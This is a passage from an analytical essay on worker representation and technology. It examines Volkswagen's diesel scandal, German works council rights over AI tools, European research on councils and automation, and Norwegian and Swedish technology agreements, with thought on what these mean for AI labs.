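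If that is true, two of the most powerful worker representatives in Germany knew six months early and did nothing effective. Both denied it, saying in a joint statement that a warning might have let them spare the company and its workforce "substantial harm", as Reuters reported in *Volkswagen Is At War With Its Former Chairman* (2017). Weil, whom Piëch had reportedly also told, called the story "fake news". Jones Day had already examined a similar account from Piëch and found no evidence for it, according to a supervisory board statement quoted by Green Car Reports.

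Piëch's account is probably the weaker one. He lost a power struggle with Winterkorn weeks after the supposed warning, and some of the people he named had opposed him. But Jones Day was working for Volkswagen, and committee members who had known would have had reason to deny it.

We learn little more about the worker members from the court cases. Investors want to know when Volkswagen should have informed the stock market, which depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The higher court in Braunschweig has taken the view that senior executives' knowledge may count, which helps the investors, according to SKW Schwarz's *Senior executives may also be responsible for “ad hoc disclosures”*. Volkswagen argued that the matter became relevant to its share price only on September 18. Neither the court's view nor Volkswagen's argument depends on what a worker director knew.

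Outsiders also cannot check how hard the worker members pressed for answers afterwards. The supervisory board set up a special committee, which Jones Day briefed orally and in confidence. In a joint statement, IG Metall and the works council promised to pursue the inquiry "without regard to persons" (IG Metall 2015, translated).

### Missing facts or missing motive

On one reading, the worker directors failed because they lacked the facts. Without a warning, they had little reason to use their right to demand a report. They also could not use their veto, because nobody brought the software to the board for a vote.

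Some of Volkswagen's engineers knew about the fraud, and as employees they could in theory have approached a worker director more easily than any other board member. But those who had helped build the device risked their jobs and possibly prosecution by reporting it, and there is no good evidence that any of them told a worker director. This is a discouraging precedent for AI labs, where the main argument for a worker role is that staff see problems first. Engineers who see a problem also need a safe way to report it to the worker director, and a board seat alone does not provide one.

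The other reading is that the worker directors had little reason to look for fraud. More sales meant more jobs, so workers, the state and the owners all wanted the company to grow, and Winterkorn was delivering growth. In *Abgaswerte & Scheinwerkverträge*, the labor lawyer Geffken (2016) notes that when Piëch tried to remove Winterkorn in April 2015, Osterloh said the workers' side wanted to extend Winterkorn's contract beyond 2016. Geffken adds that Osterloh kept supporting Winterkorn even after the fraud became public. openDemocracy reports that observers called the arrangement "co-management" because the union representatives had so much influence.

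Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) went further in *The Bug At Volkswagen*, arguing that the makeup of the board, combined with codetermination, explained the company's problematic culture. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, similarly suggested that the board had put the interests of shareholders and employees ahead of the company's long-term needs.

Support for Winterkorn is weak evidence of willful blindness, though. In the spring of 2015 the company looked like a success. Hartwich (2015), in *Germany’s corporate governance problem*, wrote that Volkswagen was hugely profitable and likely to overtake Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. A worker director who knew nothing of the fraud had good reason to keep Winterkorn in charge. Workers also stood to lose a great deal if the cheating came out, so stopping it early was in their long-term interest.

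The steering committee's decision on September 23, 2015 is more troubling. The committee, which included worker members, met five days after the news broke and formed the impression that Winterkorn had not known of the manipulation, although no investigation had been completed. Weil was also on the committee, so the worker members were not alone in trusting Winterkorn, but a more skeptical group would have waited for an investigation to finish.

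The board's lack of information explains most of what happened in September 2015, when managers withheld news that the board clearly needed. For the years before, a lack of motive is a plausible explanation, but it rests largely on inference. The two problems can also reinforce each other, since managers may tell a board less if its members rarely ask hard questions.

### The 2005 scandal and the shareholders' record

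In 2005, ten years before the emissions fraud became public, another scandal raised doubts about the independence of Volkswagen's worker representatives. Works council members had accepted payments, luxury trips and the services of prostitutes as bribes. Peter Hartz, the personnel executive, had to resign and was later convicted of breach of trust. Osterloh became head of the works council in the aftermath, according to Jungle World.

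In 2016 prosecutors began investigating several people over possibly excessive pay for Osterloh and other works council members, according to Volkswagen's *Conflicts of interest*. High pay can threaten independence more subtly than a bribe, because representatives who are paid like managers may come to see the company as managers do. Jungle World writes that Osterloh liked to see himself as almost running the group.

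This shows that Volkswagen's management once found it worthwhile to buy the goodwill of worker representatives, and that elections did not prevent it. It does not show that anyone paid worker directors to ignore diesel emissions. A frontier lab could legally win goodwill in a similar way, for instance by giving staff on a safety committee generous bonuses or promotions.

Defenders of codetermination can reply that the shareholders' directors did no better. The Porsche and Piëch families held 31.5 percent of Volkswagen's equity, Qatar 15.4 percent and Lower Saxony 12.4 percent. Owners with that much money at stake should have supervised management closely enough to find the misconduct, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016) points out. The shareholders' side had conflicts of interest as well. Hans Dieter Pötsch, who moved from management to chair the supervisory board after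 the scandal, had to leave the room whenever the board discussed his conduct in the diesel affair.

A defense of the German model published by ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, describes Volkswagen as a company that pursued expansion regardless of the consequences, with a hierarchical culture and a close-knit group of family and state owners. If that description is right, a board without any workers might have missed the fraud too.

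That reply is a convincing defense of the worker directors, since they were no more to blame than the owners. It gives less support to the hope that worker directors will catch what owners miss. Half of Volkswagen's board came from the workers' side, and the board still learned of the fraud after the regulators did.

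## Works councils and the introduction of automation and AI

Works councils deal with software more directly than supervisory boards do. Volkswagen's board, for example, never voted on the software used to cheat emissions tests. In Germany, works councils can refuse many of the programs employees use at work, including many AI tools, because those programs can record what employees do. But this power exists to protect staff from surveillance, and it gives councils little say over how a program affects customers or the public.

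### Consent, consultation and compensation

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives a works council different powers over different parts of the same project.

| Subject | What the employer must do | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that can monitor staff, rules of conduct, health protection (section 87) | Get the council's consent | The conciliation committee decides |
| Criteria for assessing staff, or for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss (sections 94 and 95) | Get the council's consent | The conciliation committee decides |
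| Planned work processes, including the use of AI (section 90) | Inform and consult the council in good time | The employer decides |
| Major changes to the operation (section 111) | Inform and consult the council, and negotiate | The employer decides on the change, but the committee can impose compensation |

The right over monitoring matters most for AI. The Act covers technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Germany's Federal Labour Court reads this broadly to include any device merely suitable for monitoring, according to the law firm Noerr's article *Can the works council act as an employer*. Most business software keeps some record of who did what and when, so the rule covers a great deal. Even Südwesttextil, an employers' association, tells textile companies in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that any AI system that could monitor staff,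 if only in theory, falls under the rule.

BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, wants parliament to apply the right only to devices whose actual purpose is monitoring. It argues that the court has contradicted the wording of the Act since 1984, and that companies have to deal with a great many new programs and updates. The lawyers have a point about the wording, but employers could easily evade a test based on purpose. For instance, they could install a program to schedule shifts and later use its records to judge employees.

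The right is also purely defensive. If an employer introduces electronic time recording, the council has a say in how it works, but it cannot demand that the employer introduce it. At an AI lab, a council could therefore delay a system that logs how staff use a powerful model, even if the security team wanted those logs, but could not require one that management didn't want.

Section 90 applies earlier, while the employer is still planning. The employer must present its plans for new work processes in time for the council's suggestions to influence them. An employer who informs the council late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to 10,000 euros, which is small compared with the cost of most software projects. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, rates the risk of ignoring this section as medium. It rates the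 risk of ignoring a consent right as high, because a court can suspend a system that is already running.

Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must also have a finance committee, whose members the works council appoints. It meets management every month to discuss matters such as investment programs, plans to cut costs and new work methods. Of the bodies in the Act, it is probably the closest to an AI lab's strategic decisions. But it has a right only to information and discussion, and management may withhold documents if sharing them would put trade secrets at risk. Companies that mainly pursue scientific aims do not need a finance committee.

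### The right to an AI expert

A council can hardly judge an AI system without technical help. For a long time it had to show that it needed an outside expert. In a 1987 judgment published by Haufe, a legal information service, the Federal Labour Court rejected a council's request for experts on its employer's computer systems, ruling that the council first had to ask the employer for information and try to understand the systems itself.

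A 2021 reform removed this hurdle for AI. When a council's work requires it to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now treats an expert as necessary, and the employer pays. The bill sent to the Bundesrat (2021), the upper house of parliament, also made clear that the planning rights in section 90 apply to AI. Another change confirmed that a company needs the council's consent to its hiring or dismissal criteria even if an AI system drafts them.

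The council must still agree on the details with the employer, so the two sides can argue about the choice of expert and the cost. The expert also starts work only once there is something to assess, whereas unions in Norway and Sweden have experimented with having their own permanent experts. German councils and employers may agree on a permanent AI expert, but the law does not require one.

These rules may soon change. According to Covington, the governing coalition wants to let employers introduce AI more quickly and easily while respecting codetermination, and expects employers' associations and unions to work out proposals. But the EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers' representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This is only a right to information, though it will apply in countries whose own laws give workers less.

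### Conciliation and secrecy

When a council refuses consent, the employer usually turns to the conciliation committee. If the two sides cannot agree on its chair, who has the tie-breaking vote, the labor court appoints one. The employer pays the committee's costs, including the chair's fee, so a council with no money of its own can afford a dispute. If one side refuses to take part, the chair and the other side can decide without it.

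Either side then has two weeks to ask the labor court to find that the committee exceeded its powers. The Act requires the committee to take account of the interests of the business and of the employees concerned, but does not mention anyone else's. A chair would therefore have little legal basis for ruling against an AI tool on the ground that it might harm the public.

The committee can impose a decision only where the law gives it that power, as it does for monitoring. On a section 90 matter, such as the general design of a work process, it acts only if both sides agree to involve it.

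Council members must also keep trade secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential. Revealing one can bring a fine or up to a year in prison, or up to two years if the member did it for gain or to cause harm. Outside experts have the same duty. The rule is narrower than the one for supervisory board members, and a council may tell staff about matters the employer has not marked as secret.

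Council members are allowed to share secrets with each other and with the worker members of the supervisory board. A council that learned of a dangerous product could alert one of these board members, who could demand a report from management.

### One AI tool from plan to agreement

A hypothetical example shows how the rights fit together. An insurer with 800 employees in one building plans to buy an AI system that reads claims and drafts decisions for clerks to check. The system records how long each clerk takes. Management expects to need 70 fewer clerks.

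The insurer must tell the works council about its plan while the plan can still change, and hand over the relevant documents. The council hires an expert, who finds that the system times every clerk and tends to reject valid claims from people with rare illnesses. The council can raise both problems. At this stage it can delay the project a little, because the insurer has to consult it properly, but it cannot block anything.

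Timing the clerks brings the system under section 87, so the insurer needs the council's consent before the clerks start using it. If management switches the system on anyway, the council can ask the labor court for an injunction. Employees may also be free to ignore instructions that depend on the system until the council agrees or the committee rules. If the insurer wants to use the times to grade clerks, it also needs consent to the grading criteria.

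The council cannot veto the system because of the rejected claims. It could refuse to consent to monitoring until the insurer agreed to better testing, and an insurer in a hurry might accept. But management could take the dispute to the conciliation committee, which could settle how the system handles clerks' data without addressing the rejected claims. The people with rare illnesses would then depend on the insurer's goodwill or on a regulator.

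Most such disputes can end in a works agreement, a written contract between the council and the employer that binds the whole workplace. IG Metall advises ruling out the monitoring of performance and behavior from the start, because employees fear it most. Councils and employers can work from the annotated model agreement in *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) by HUMAINE, a federally funded research center in Bochum. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, has its own guide, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026).

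In such an agreement, the insurer might promise to delete individual times after a day, never to use them in disciplinary cases and to show the council each major update. Clerks could not sign these protections away without the council's approval. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, either side can end it with three months' notice. But where the law requires the council's consent, the terms stay in force until the two sides agree on new ones or the committee decides, which makes them much harder to escape than a voluntary promise.

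Separate rules apply to the 70 jobs. Introducing an entirely new work method can count as a major change under section 111 if it may seriously disadvantage a large part of the staff. The insurer then has to negotiate over whether, when and how to make the change. Mediation and the conciliation committee can prolong these talks, but neither can make the insurer keep the clerks. Some courts may grant an injunction if the insurer goes ahead before negotiating, though Covington calls such injunctions controversial.

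The council can enforce a social plan, which compensates people who lose out, for example with severance pay or the cost of moving. If the insurer were only cutting staff, without changing how people worked, the council could do this only if at least 80 people, a tenth of the workforce, were losing their jobs. That threshold does not apply if the new system counts as an entirely new work method. A company less than four years old would usually be exempt from a compulsory social plan, an exception that could help a young AI firm.

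The council can therefore stop the insurer from timing its clerks, at least until the committee rules, but it can only make replacing them more expensive. Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, interviewed the head of human resources at a real software company that had laid off clerks whose routine work a chatbot had taken over. The manager did not seem to regret the layoffs.

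### ChatGPT through private accounts

In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court had to decide whether a company needed its works council's consent before letting staff use ChatGPT. The company, a global maker of medical technology, let employees use AI tools voluntarily through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert 2024). It published guidelines and a manual on its intranet and told employees to label work they had produced with AI. The group works council, which represents staff across several related companies, asked for an injunction against both the tools and the guidelines.

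The court refused. It found that ChatGPT, used through private accounts and not installed on the employer's equipment, was not a monitoring device under the Act, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources managers. The council's consent right also covers employees' conduct, but the court held that the guidelines only covered how people did their work, which is outside that right. The court also rejected a claim based on health protection, according to Employment Law Worldview, a law firm's blog.

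According to SKW Schwarz, the result depended on how the company had provided the tool. If the company had bought accounts for its staff and could see how they used them, the court would probably have found that the council had a veto. Whether the council has this right, its strongest, can therefore depend on who holds the account, even when the same people use the same model for the same work.

Littler, the law firm that obtained the ruling for the employer, describes it as the first decision on the question. It came from a court at the lowest level in an application for urgent relief, so other courts may decide differently. The ruling also covered only consent, so a company that copied the arrangement might still have to discuss its plans with the council under section 90.

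Private use of AI is common. Kalff and Simbeck surveyed 410 human resources managers in Germany in February 2025, and 183 reported informal use of AI tools, regardless of their employer's policy. Such use may give the company much of the benefit of AI without needing the works council's consent. But the company also loses control over what staff type into the tools, which could give management good reason to prefer an official system and a negotiated agreement. Private accounts are also not an option for AI that depends on a company's own data.

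### The French suspensions

French works councils have a weaker right. A company only has to consult its council, an elected staff committee, before introducing new technology. But French courts enforced this right more firmly in 2025.

In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled against a company that had started piloting several AI tools during the consultation. Employees were already using the tools, so the court treated the pilot as the first stage of introducing them. It ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was over. Other French courts made similar orders later that year.

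The Hamburg council had a strong right, but it was of no use because it did not cover the tool. The French committee's right was modest, but a judge was willing to enforce it by suspending the tools. The French orders only delayed the companies, which could resume once they had consulted the committee, but the delay was useful because the tools had not yet become part of everyday work. Applying the consultation requirement to pilots is especially important for AI, because a company could otherwise call almost any early use a test and consult its staff only after making the decision.

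### Late and incomplete information

There is little good evidence on how often management informs councils too late. The Nanterre case shows it happens, but court cases are a poor guide to how often, since councils that get early and full information have no reason to sue. Research on how companies introduce AI suggests several reasons why councils might learn too little.

The employer may not fully understand the tool either. Kalff and Simbeck point out that different people, often at different companies, develop, install and use an AI tool. A council can demand every document its employer has about a program for ranking job applicants, but the most important facts may be with the vendor. When Kalff and Simbeck held group discussions with outside specialists who advise councils, one of the main topics was what a council needs to know before it can approve a tool.

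AI can also enter a workplace without being clearly introduced as something new. One company in the interviews had sold shift-planning software for nearly twenty years before it added machine learning to predict staffing needs. A council that approved the original program might see only another update. The monitoring right helps because it covers the use of a device as well as its introduction, and Covington notes that a newly elected council can claim it over systems that were already running. But a council has to notice the change before it can use the right.

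Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found that works councils in Austria did not make full use of the country's detailed legal provisions on electronic surveillance, often because they lacked expertise. Germany's right to an AI expert addresses this weakness, but it cannot help a council that does not know about the system.

### Systems that cross sites and borders

A local works council represents one workplace, but software often spans many. One branch's council asked the Federal Labour Court to prohibit headsets that staff used to talk to each other at work. SHRM reports that the court held the local council was not responsible because the system extended beyond its branch. Workers still have a veto in such cases, but it generally belongs to a central council for the whole company, so a local council that objects to a system may be unable to block it.

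Sending data abroad does not necessarily remove a German works council's rights. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a company used camera images to check whether employees were keeping their distance and sent the files abroad to make them anonymous. According to the IOE, an international employers' organization, a German court found that this violated the works council's consent rights and that the transfer broke a works agreement. The employees in the pictures worked in Germany, so it did not matter where the computers were.

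Moving the work itself is more effective. If the insurer closed its claims department and had a subsidiary in another country do the work with AI, the German council could demand negotiations and compensation for the clerks, but it could not stop the move and would have no rights over how the subsidiary used the system. Reliable figures on companies that move work to avoid a works council are hard to find, partly because lower wages or taxes could explain the same decision. The possibility still weakens a council's bargaining position, since management can mention it during negotiations without ever moving the work.

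### Worker representation and robots

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found, in a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, that those with works councils automated more than those without. Councils might be expected to reduce automation if they can delay new technology and demand concessions.

The study used the 2019 European Company Survey, which asked managers at workplaces with at least ten employees about their technology and how they run the business. About a quarter of the workplaces had a union, a works council or another official body representing staff. About 7 percent used robots, and 45 percent used digital tools to analyze data and improve production or services.

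Among workplaces in the same country and industry, those with representation were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots. Much of that gap had little to do with representation, since large workplaces are more likely to have both a works council and robots. When the economists also accounted for size, age, type of workforce and competition, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, still about a fifth of the overall rate of robot use. For the data tools, the gap fell from 15 points to 3.8.

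The economists then tested several explanations. Representation was associated with more robots, but it should have been associated with fewer if it mainly caused delay or made employers afraid that workers would claim the profits from new machines. The association hardly changed when the economists controlled for recent strikes, which is evidence against the explanation that employers buy robots to escape difficult workers. It also didn't depend on representatives having a strong influence over dismissals, though it should have if employers were automating because they found it hard to fire people.

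Higher wages were harder to rule out as an explanation because the survey had no pay data, but the indirect evidence was against them. The link between representation and robots appeared where wage bargaining was more centralized, and a local works council should have less effect on pay there.

The results best fit the explanation that representatives help a workplace adapt. Where representatives had a moderate or great influence on training, robot use was 2.9 points higher than in workplaces without representation, but there was no clear difference where they had little or no influence. The results for working time were similar. Employees may be less hostile to a machine if their council secures retraining, and those who trust their representatives may give managers information that helps them install it properly.

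These findings do not prove that representation leads companies to buy robots. The survey is a cross-section, observing each workplace only once, so it cannot show which came first. A factory might install robots, and its workers might then elect a council because they were worried about their jobs. Or good managers might both invest in machines and get along well with representatives. Controlling for size and industry does not account for factors the survey never measured. In *Robots and Worker Voice*, an earlier version of the work, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020) state that their findings do not have a causal interpretation.

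The 2023 study therefore added a test from Italy, where workers can claim a right to representation in firms with more than 15 employees. The economists compared about 2,400 firms with roughly 10 to 20 employees, assuming that firms just above and just below the threshold are otherwise similar. Above the threshold, representation was 9.3 percentage points more common and investment in advanced digital tools was 5.7 points more common. Investment in robots showed no clear difference.

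The Italian result is evidence against the idea that representation discourages firms from investing in digital technology, but the effect seems too large to come from representation alone. Only about 9 in 100 firms gained a representative body because they were above the 15-employee threshold. If those bodies explained all the extra investment, each would have raised its firm's chance of investing by about 60 percentage points. Other rules also change at that threshold, including protection against unfair dismissal and access to a wage subsidy for firms in crisis. The economists tried to account for these rules, but some of the effect may still come from them. Small firms also rarely buy robots, so the test could easily fail to detect an effect on robot purchases.

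Germany may be an exception to the European pattern. Belloc and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Genz and others in which works councils reduced the use of digital technology in German plants. The effect reversed in plants where many employees did physically demanding work. Both findings make sense if councils judge technology by how it affects their members' jobs. For example, they may welcome a robot that lifts heavy parts but not a program that tracks office workers.

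Yet representation does not seem to keep out monitoring technology across Europe. Using the same survey, Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) found in *Contested Transparency* that workplaces with representation were more likely to use data analysis to monitor employees' performance. A comparison of firms around legal size thresholds suggested the same relationship.

They explain this with a model in which representation has two opposite effects. Representatives limit how far an employer can use monitoring data to punish people, which makes monitoring less valuable to the employer. But those limits also make employees resent monitoring less, so they work more willingly under it. If the second effect is larger, an employer with a works council has more reason to install a monitoring system than one without.

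That is encouraging for employers who fear a veto, and it fits the advice to negotiate safeguards early, but it is less so for anyone who hopes that councils will stop dangerous technology. Even on surveillance, where employees have an obvious reason to object and some countries let them refuse, representation seems to be associated with acceptance more often than refusal. The survey does not record what conditions the representatives won in return, so its figures don't distinguish a workplace that deletes its monitoring data every evening from one that keeps the data for years.

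## Technology agreements in Norway and Sweden

German works councils usually get involved once an employer has a particular program in mind, and may then need to find an expert to explain it. Norwegian metalworkers started earlier. In 1971 their union began studying how computers worked and what its members wanted from them, and by 1975 Norway had a national agreement on computer systems at work. Later agreements still give workers unusually good rights to information about technology, but no general veto over it.

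### The metalworkers and the computing researchers

The union's main partner was Kristen Nygaard, research director at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo. With Ole-Johan Dahl, Nygaard had designed Simula, a programming language for simulating systems such as queues in a shop or the flow of goods through a warehouse. Companies used it to redesign production, which Nygaard recalls in the essay *How many basic choices do we really make?* tended to make the content and pace of jobs worse for employees. Nygaard wanted analysts to work out the best arrangement twice, once for managers' aims and once for employees', and to show both results to both sides. The companies that controlled the money did not take this seriously, so in 1967 Nygaard turned to the unions.

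Local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union were already asking their head office about numerically controlled machines, which follow programmed instructions. In 1970 the union's congress resolved to resist systems that treated people as a "mechanical and programmable production factor". Where managers would not cooperate, the union would do its own studies. Elgsaas and Hegna (2009) report in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* that the union then applied for public research money to build knowledge "at least equal" to the employers'.

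The committee that handled the application met in the offices of the industry's employers' association. The association distrusted the Computing Center's "radical researchers" and tried to move the project to a technical institute in Trondheim. The union refused, and work began in Oslo in January 1971. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call it the first major research project in Norway that a union carried out without employers taking part. But four companies had to let the team see all the information about their planning, control and data systems, which Nygaard attributes to the strength of Norwegian unions.

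### What the local unions produced

The first plan was a conventional one in which two researchers would examine the systems at the four companies, interview union members about what they wanted, and write guidelines. Over the summer of 1971 Nygaard became uneasy that the project would produce reports and two well-informed researchers, while the members would learn little and get no practice in using the findings. The interviews would also be of little use, since members who knew little about computers could hardly say what they wanted from them.

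The researchers went back to the steering committee and proposed redefining results as actions by the union, nationally or locally. A report would be useful only if it led to such an action. They insisted on a vote, and the committee agreed unanimously.

The team first wrote a textbook for union members on planning and data processing, and finished it in May 1972. Each local union then formed working groups of six to eight people, about 30 members at each site, and chose its own subject. Members wrote much of the reports themselves and presented them to their colleagues.

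The union at Hydraulikk, in Brattvåg, drew up a program for its own dealings with the company. The union at the Kongsberg weapons factory evaluated a new control system. Members at the electrical manufacturer NEBB, in Oslo, studied the organization of work and the systems that controlled it. Members at the Øglænd bicycle factory examined the plans for a new production building. By the time the project ended in spring 1973, about 120 people had helped write eight reports.

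The clearest success was at one of the four companies. According to Nygaard, the local union there studied a production control system and got it changed in several important ways. This is better evidence of influence than a report, but Nygaard led the project and does not describe the changes. The union had public money, unusual access and help from outside researchers, so an ordinary local branch might not have managed the same.

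### From a tire factory to a national agreement

In 1974 the rubber company Viking-Askim wanted a new data system to control car tire production. The local union asked Nygaard for help in the negotiations and won a right to information and a right to take part in designing, introducing and using such systems. Elgsaas and Hegna call this the world's first data agreement.

The national agreement followed within a year. The metalworkers had demanded one at the 1973 congress of LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, as Hagen (2026) recounts in *LO hadde en hånd på rattet da datamaskinene kom*. LO signed it with the national employers' federation in 1975, and public-sector unions reached a similar agreement with the government.

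A contract covers only the employers who are party to it. LO had close ties to the governing Labour Party, however, and the Working Environment Act, adopted in 1977, extended the main idea to every enterprise in Norway. Employers had to keep workers and their representatives informed about systems for planning and carrying out work, whether or not they involved computers, and about planned changes to them. Employers also had to train them to understand the systems, and workers were to "take part in designing them".

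### How the agreement works

The 1975 agreement let unions elect shop stewards for computing, known as data stewards. A data steward is an ordinary employee who follows new systems on behalf of the colleagues who elected them. Unions also gained the right to negotiate over privacy.

LO and Virke's *The Basic Agreement 2022-2025* (2022), a contract between LO and an employers' federation, includes a modern example in its annex on technology, which covers automation and administrative systems as well as computers. The company must inform stewards about relevant plans, including long-term plans, pilot projects and research, as early as possible and in language that people without special knowledge can understand. The language requirement addresses an old complaint, since workers had often dealt with company computer experts who could not explain their systems or see the problems they caused.

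The data steward can see all the documentation on the hardware and software that the annex covers. The company must provide the training the steward needs, which may include courses on systems and project management thorough enough for the steward to help design a system. The agreement also recommends giving groups of data stewards the time they need. Stewards can make reasonable use of the company's specialists. They can also bring in an outside expert, normally at the company's expense, but only if management agrees. German law, by contrast, treats an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI.

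The annex is weaker on timing than it first appears. Stewards must be able to give their views before the company carries out a decision, but not necessarily before it makes one. Before a system is finally chosen, the two sides "should discuss" how employees can take part in the choice. A company could follow this wording and still wait to consult its stewards until only one supplier was left.

The steward has no veto either, although employers accepted a union veto on a narrower subject in the same contract. Another annex covers time and motion studies, in which an observer measures how long each task takes. If the results will help to set pay, the company needs the local union's agreement before the studies can start. The unions have only a right to be consulted about computer systems, perhaps because time and motion studies affect a worker's pay more directly.

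At an AI lab, such an agreement would cover the models that staff use in their work. A data steward could read the documentation for an internal coding agent, ask for an explanation in plain language and hear about pilots. The annex also requires a company to define what a computer system is for and consult the stewards before using it for anything else. If the lab later wanted to let the coding agent launch training runs, it would have to consult the steward first. These rights are valuable because outsiders can see very little of internal deployment. But they would not cover the public release of the same model, and the lab could let the agent launch training runs even if the steward objected.

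### Sweden's Codetermination Act

Sweden relied more on a general law, the Codetermination Act of 1976, which has been in force since January 1977 and does not single out technology. It requires an employer to start negotiations with the union before deciding on any major change to the business or to the working conditions of the union's members. The employer must wait for the talks to finish unless there are exceptionally strong reasons to act sooner. If local talks fail, the union can take the matter to the national level, which can delay the decision further.

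The law requires the employer to negotiate but does not require the two sides to agree, and after the talks the employer decides. An employer who skips the talks may have to pay the union damages, but the decision normally stands. The employer's duty to start talks mainly covers unions with which it has a collective agreement, so it would do little for staff at a lab that had never signed one.

The Act gives unions one real veto, which covers the hiring of contractors. An employer generally has to negotiate with the union before hiring a contractor, and the union can block the arrangement if it would probably break the law or a collective agreement, or go against accepted practice in the industry. The veto is meant to stop companies from escaping their obligations by using disreputable contractors. It does not let a union reject a contractor merely because employees could do the job.

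Suppose a Swedish AI lab with a collective agreement plans to close its safety-testing department and give the work to a cheap outside firm. Closing the department is a major change, so the lab must negotiate with the union before deciding. The testers can explain what the outside firm would miss, and the talks may last several weeks. If the union finds that the firm evades taxes or ignores the industry's pay agreement, it may be able to veto the contract. If the firm is law-abiding but bad at testing AI models, the union can only try to persuade the lab not to hire it. The Act's rules on contractors also exempt short, temporary jobs and work that needs special expertise, and the lab might argue that safety testing needs such expertise.

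It is less clear that releasing a new model would count as a major change to the business. A lab that releases models every few months could argue that the next one is routine, but the first release of a system that could attack computer networks might count.

Swedish unions wanted more detailed rules on technology, and in 1982 the main private-sector unions and employers signed a development agreement. It called for early union involvement in technical change and let local unions bring in outside consultants at the company's expense. But it kept the Act's basic arrangement, in which workers can influence decisions that the employer makes.

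### Stewards in practice

Norway's technology agreements came to cover 90 percent of workplaces, according to *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, a New Zealand newspaper report of a seminar where Nygaard spoke. Nygaard put the number of data stewards at about 2,000 and wrote that Norway had few, if any, information systems that spied on their users.

Elgsaas and Hegna conclude that computers entered Norwegian working life in the 1970s and 1980s mostly without conflict, in large part because of union involvement and the 1977 law. This may be right, but Elgsaas sat on the metalworkers' steering committee, and the study does not compare Norway with a country that lacked such rules. The low level of conflict could also mean that stewards seldom challenged anything important.

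Researchers who studied how unions used the new rights were less enthusiastic. Stewards often joined a project after managers had settled its main features, and many did not know enough about computing to propose an alternative. Training helped, but a few courses could not teach a part-time steward as much as a supplier's engineers knew. In 1994 Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued that the Scandinavian projects had left managers' control over technology mostly intact. Morten Kyng, a Danish computer scientist who had worked on several of them, disputed this. The critics seem to be right about the law, since neither country gave workers a general power to refuse a system. It is harder to say how many systems improved because a steward asked a good question early, since companies had little reason to record such cases.

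Training could not give local unions influence over the companies that supplied their employers' technology. In the late 1970s, a Swedish project called DEMOS followed the Norwegian example and helped local unions investigate the systems their employers planned to use. The unions learned a lot, but their employers mostly bought finished products. A local union could ask for different settings or better training, but it could not get a manufacturer to redesign a product already on the market.

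### UTOPIA

UTOPIA was an attempt to influence new technology before the supplier had finished designing it. The project ran from 1981 to about 1985 and brought the Nordic graphic workers' unions together with Swedish and Danish researchers, including Kyng. Newspapers were replacing metal type with computers, and typographers feared losing both their skills and their jobs. The project set out to design tools for page layout and image processing that skilled typographers would want to use. In Britain, workers at Lucas Aerospace had gone further in the 1970s by proposing entirely different products for their company to make.

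At first the typographers and researchers struggled to understand each other. Written descriptions of a future computer system meant little to people who had never used one, so the group built mock-ups out of plywood, paper and cardboard boxes. A typographer could sit at a pretend workstation and act out making up a page while a researcher changed the paper "screen" by hand. If a step was awkward, the group could alter the design in minutes, long before anyone wrote code.

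UTOPIA also worked with a supplier developing a newspaper system, which the Stockholm tabloid *Aftonbladet* tested. The supplier used some of the group's ideas, but the system had little commercial success. Cheap desktop publishing software soon let other people do much of the typographers' work. The project's methods outlasted the system, and designers of many kinds now build rough prototypes with future users.

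UTOPIA showed that workers with no technical background could make useful design decisions if they joined early enough and had something to try out. It gave them no power over a supplier that wanted to ignore them, or over customers who preferred a cheaper product. Staff at an AI lab would be better placed than the typographers or the data stewards because they work for the supplier. They are present while the design can still change, and many of them understand it as well as their managers do. But they would lack the backing that the metalworkers had, above all a large union and a friendly government.

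### The agreements and AI

The Norwegian rules are still in force. The current Working Environment Act keeps the right to take part in designing systems, and LO's main agreement with NHO, the successor to the federation that signed in 1975, now runs to the end of 2029. The changes listed in LO and NHO's *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025) do not mention AI, but the old wording is broad enough to cover it. LO and NHO also recognized that stewards need to meet managers at the level where decisions are really made, and they set up a committee on cooperation within corporate groups. A change here is still under discussion, but it could be important for a multinational lab.

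Some unions already apply the old rights to AI. *KI og medbestemmelse* (2026), a set of training slides from the state employees' union, NTL, for union representatives in the defense sector, cites the right to the earliest and clearest possible information and the employer's duty to give representatives a technical introduction. The union for commercial and office workers, now known as HK, ran its own computing project after the metalworkers did and has an AI guide for stewards.

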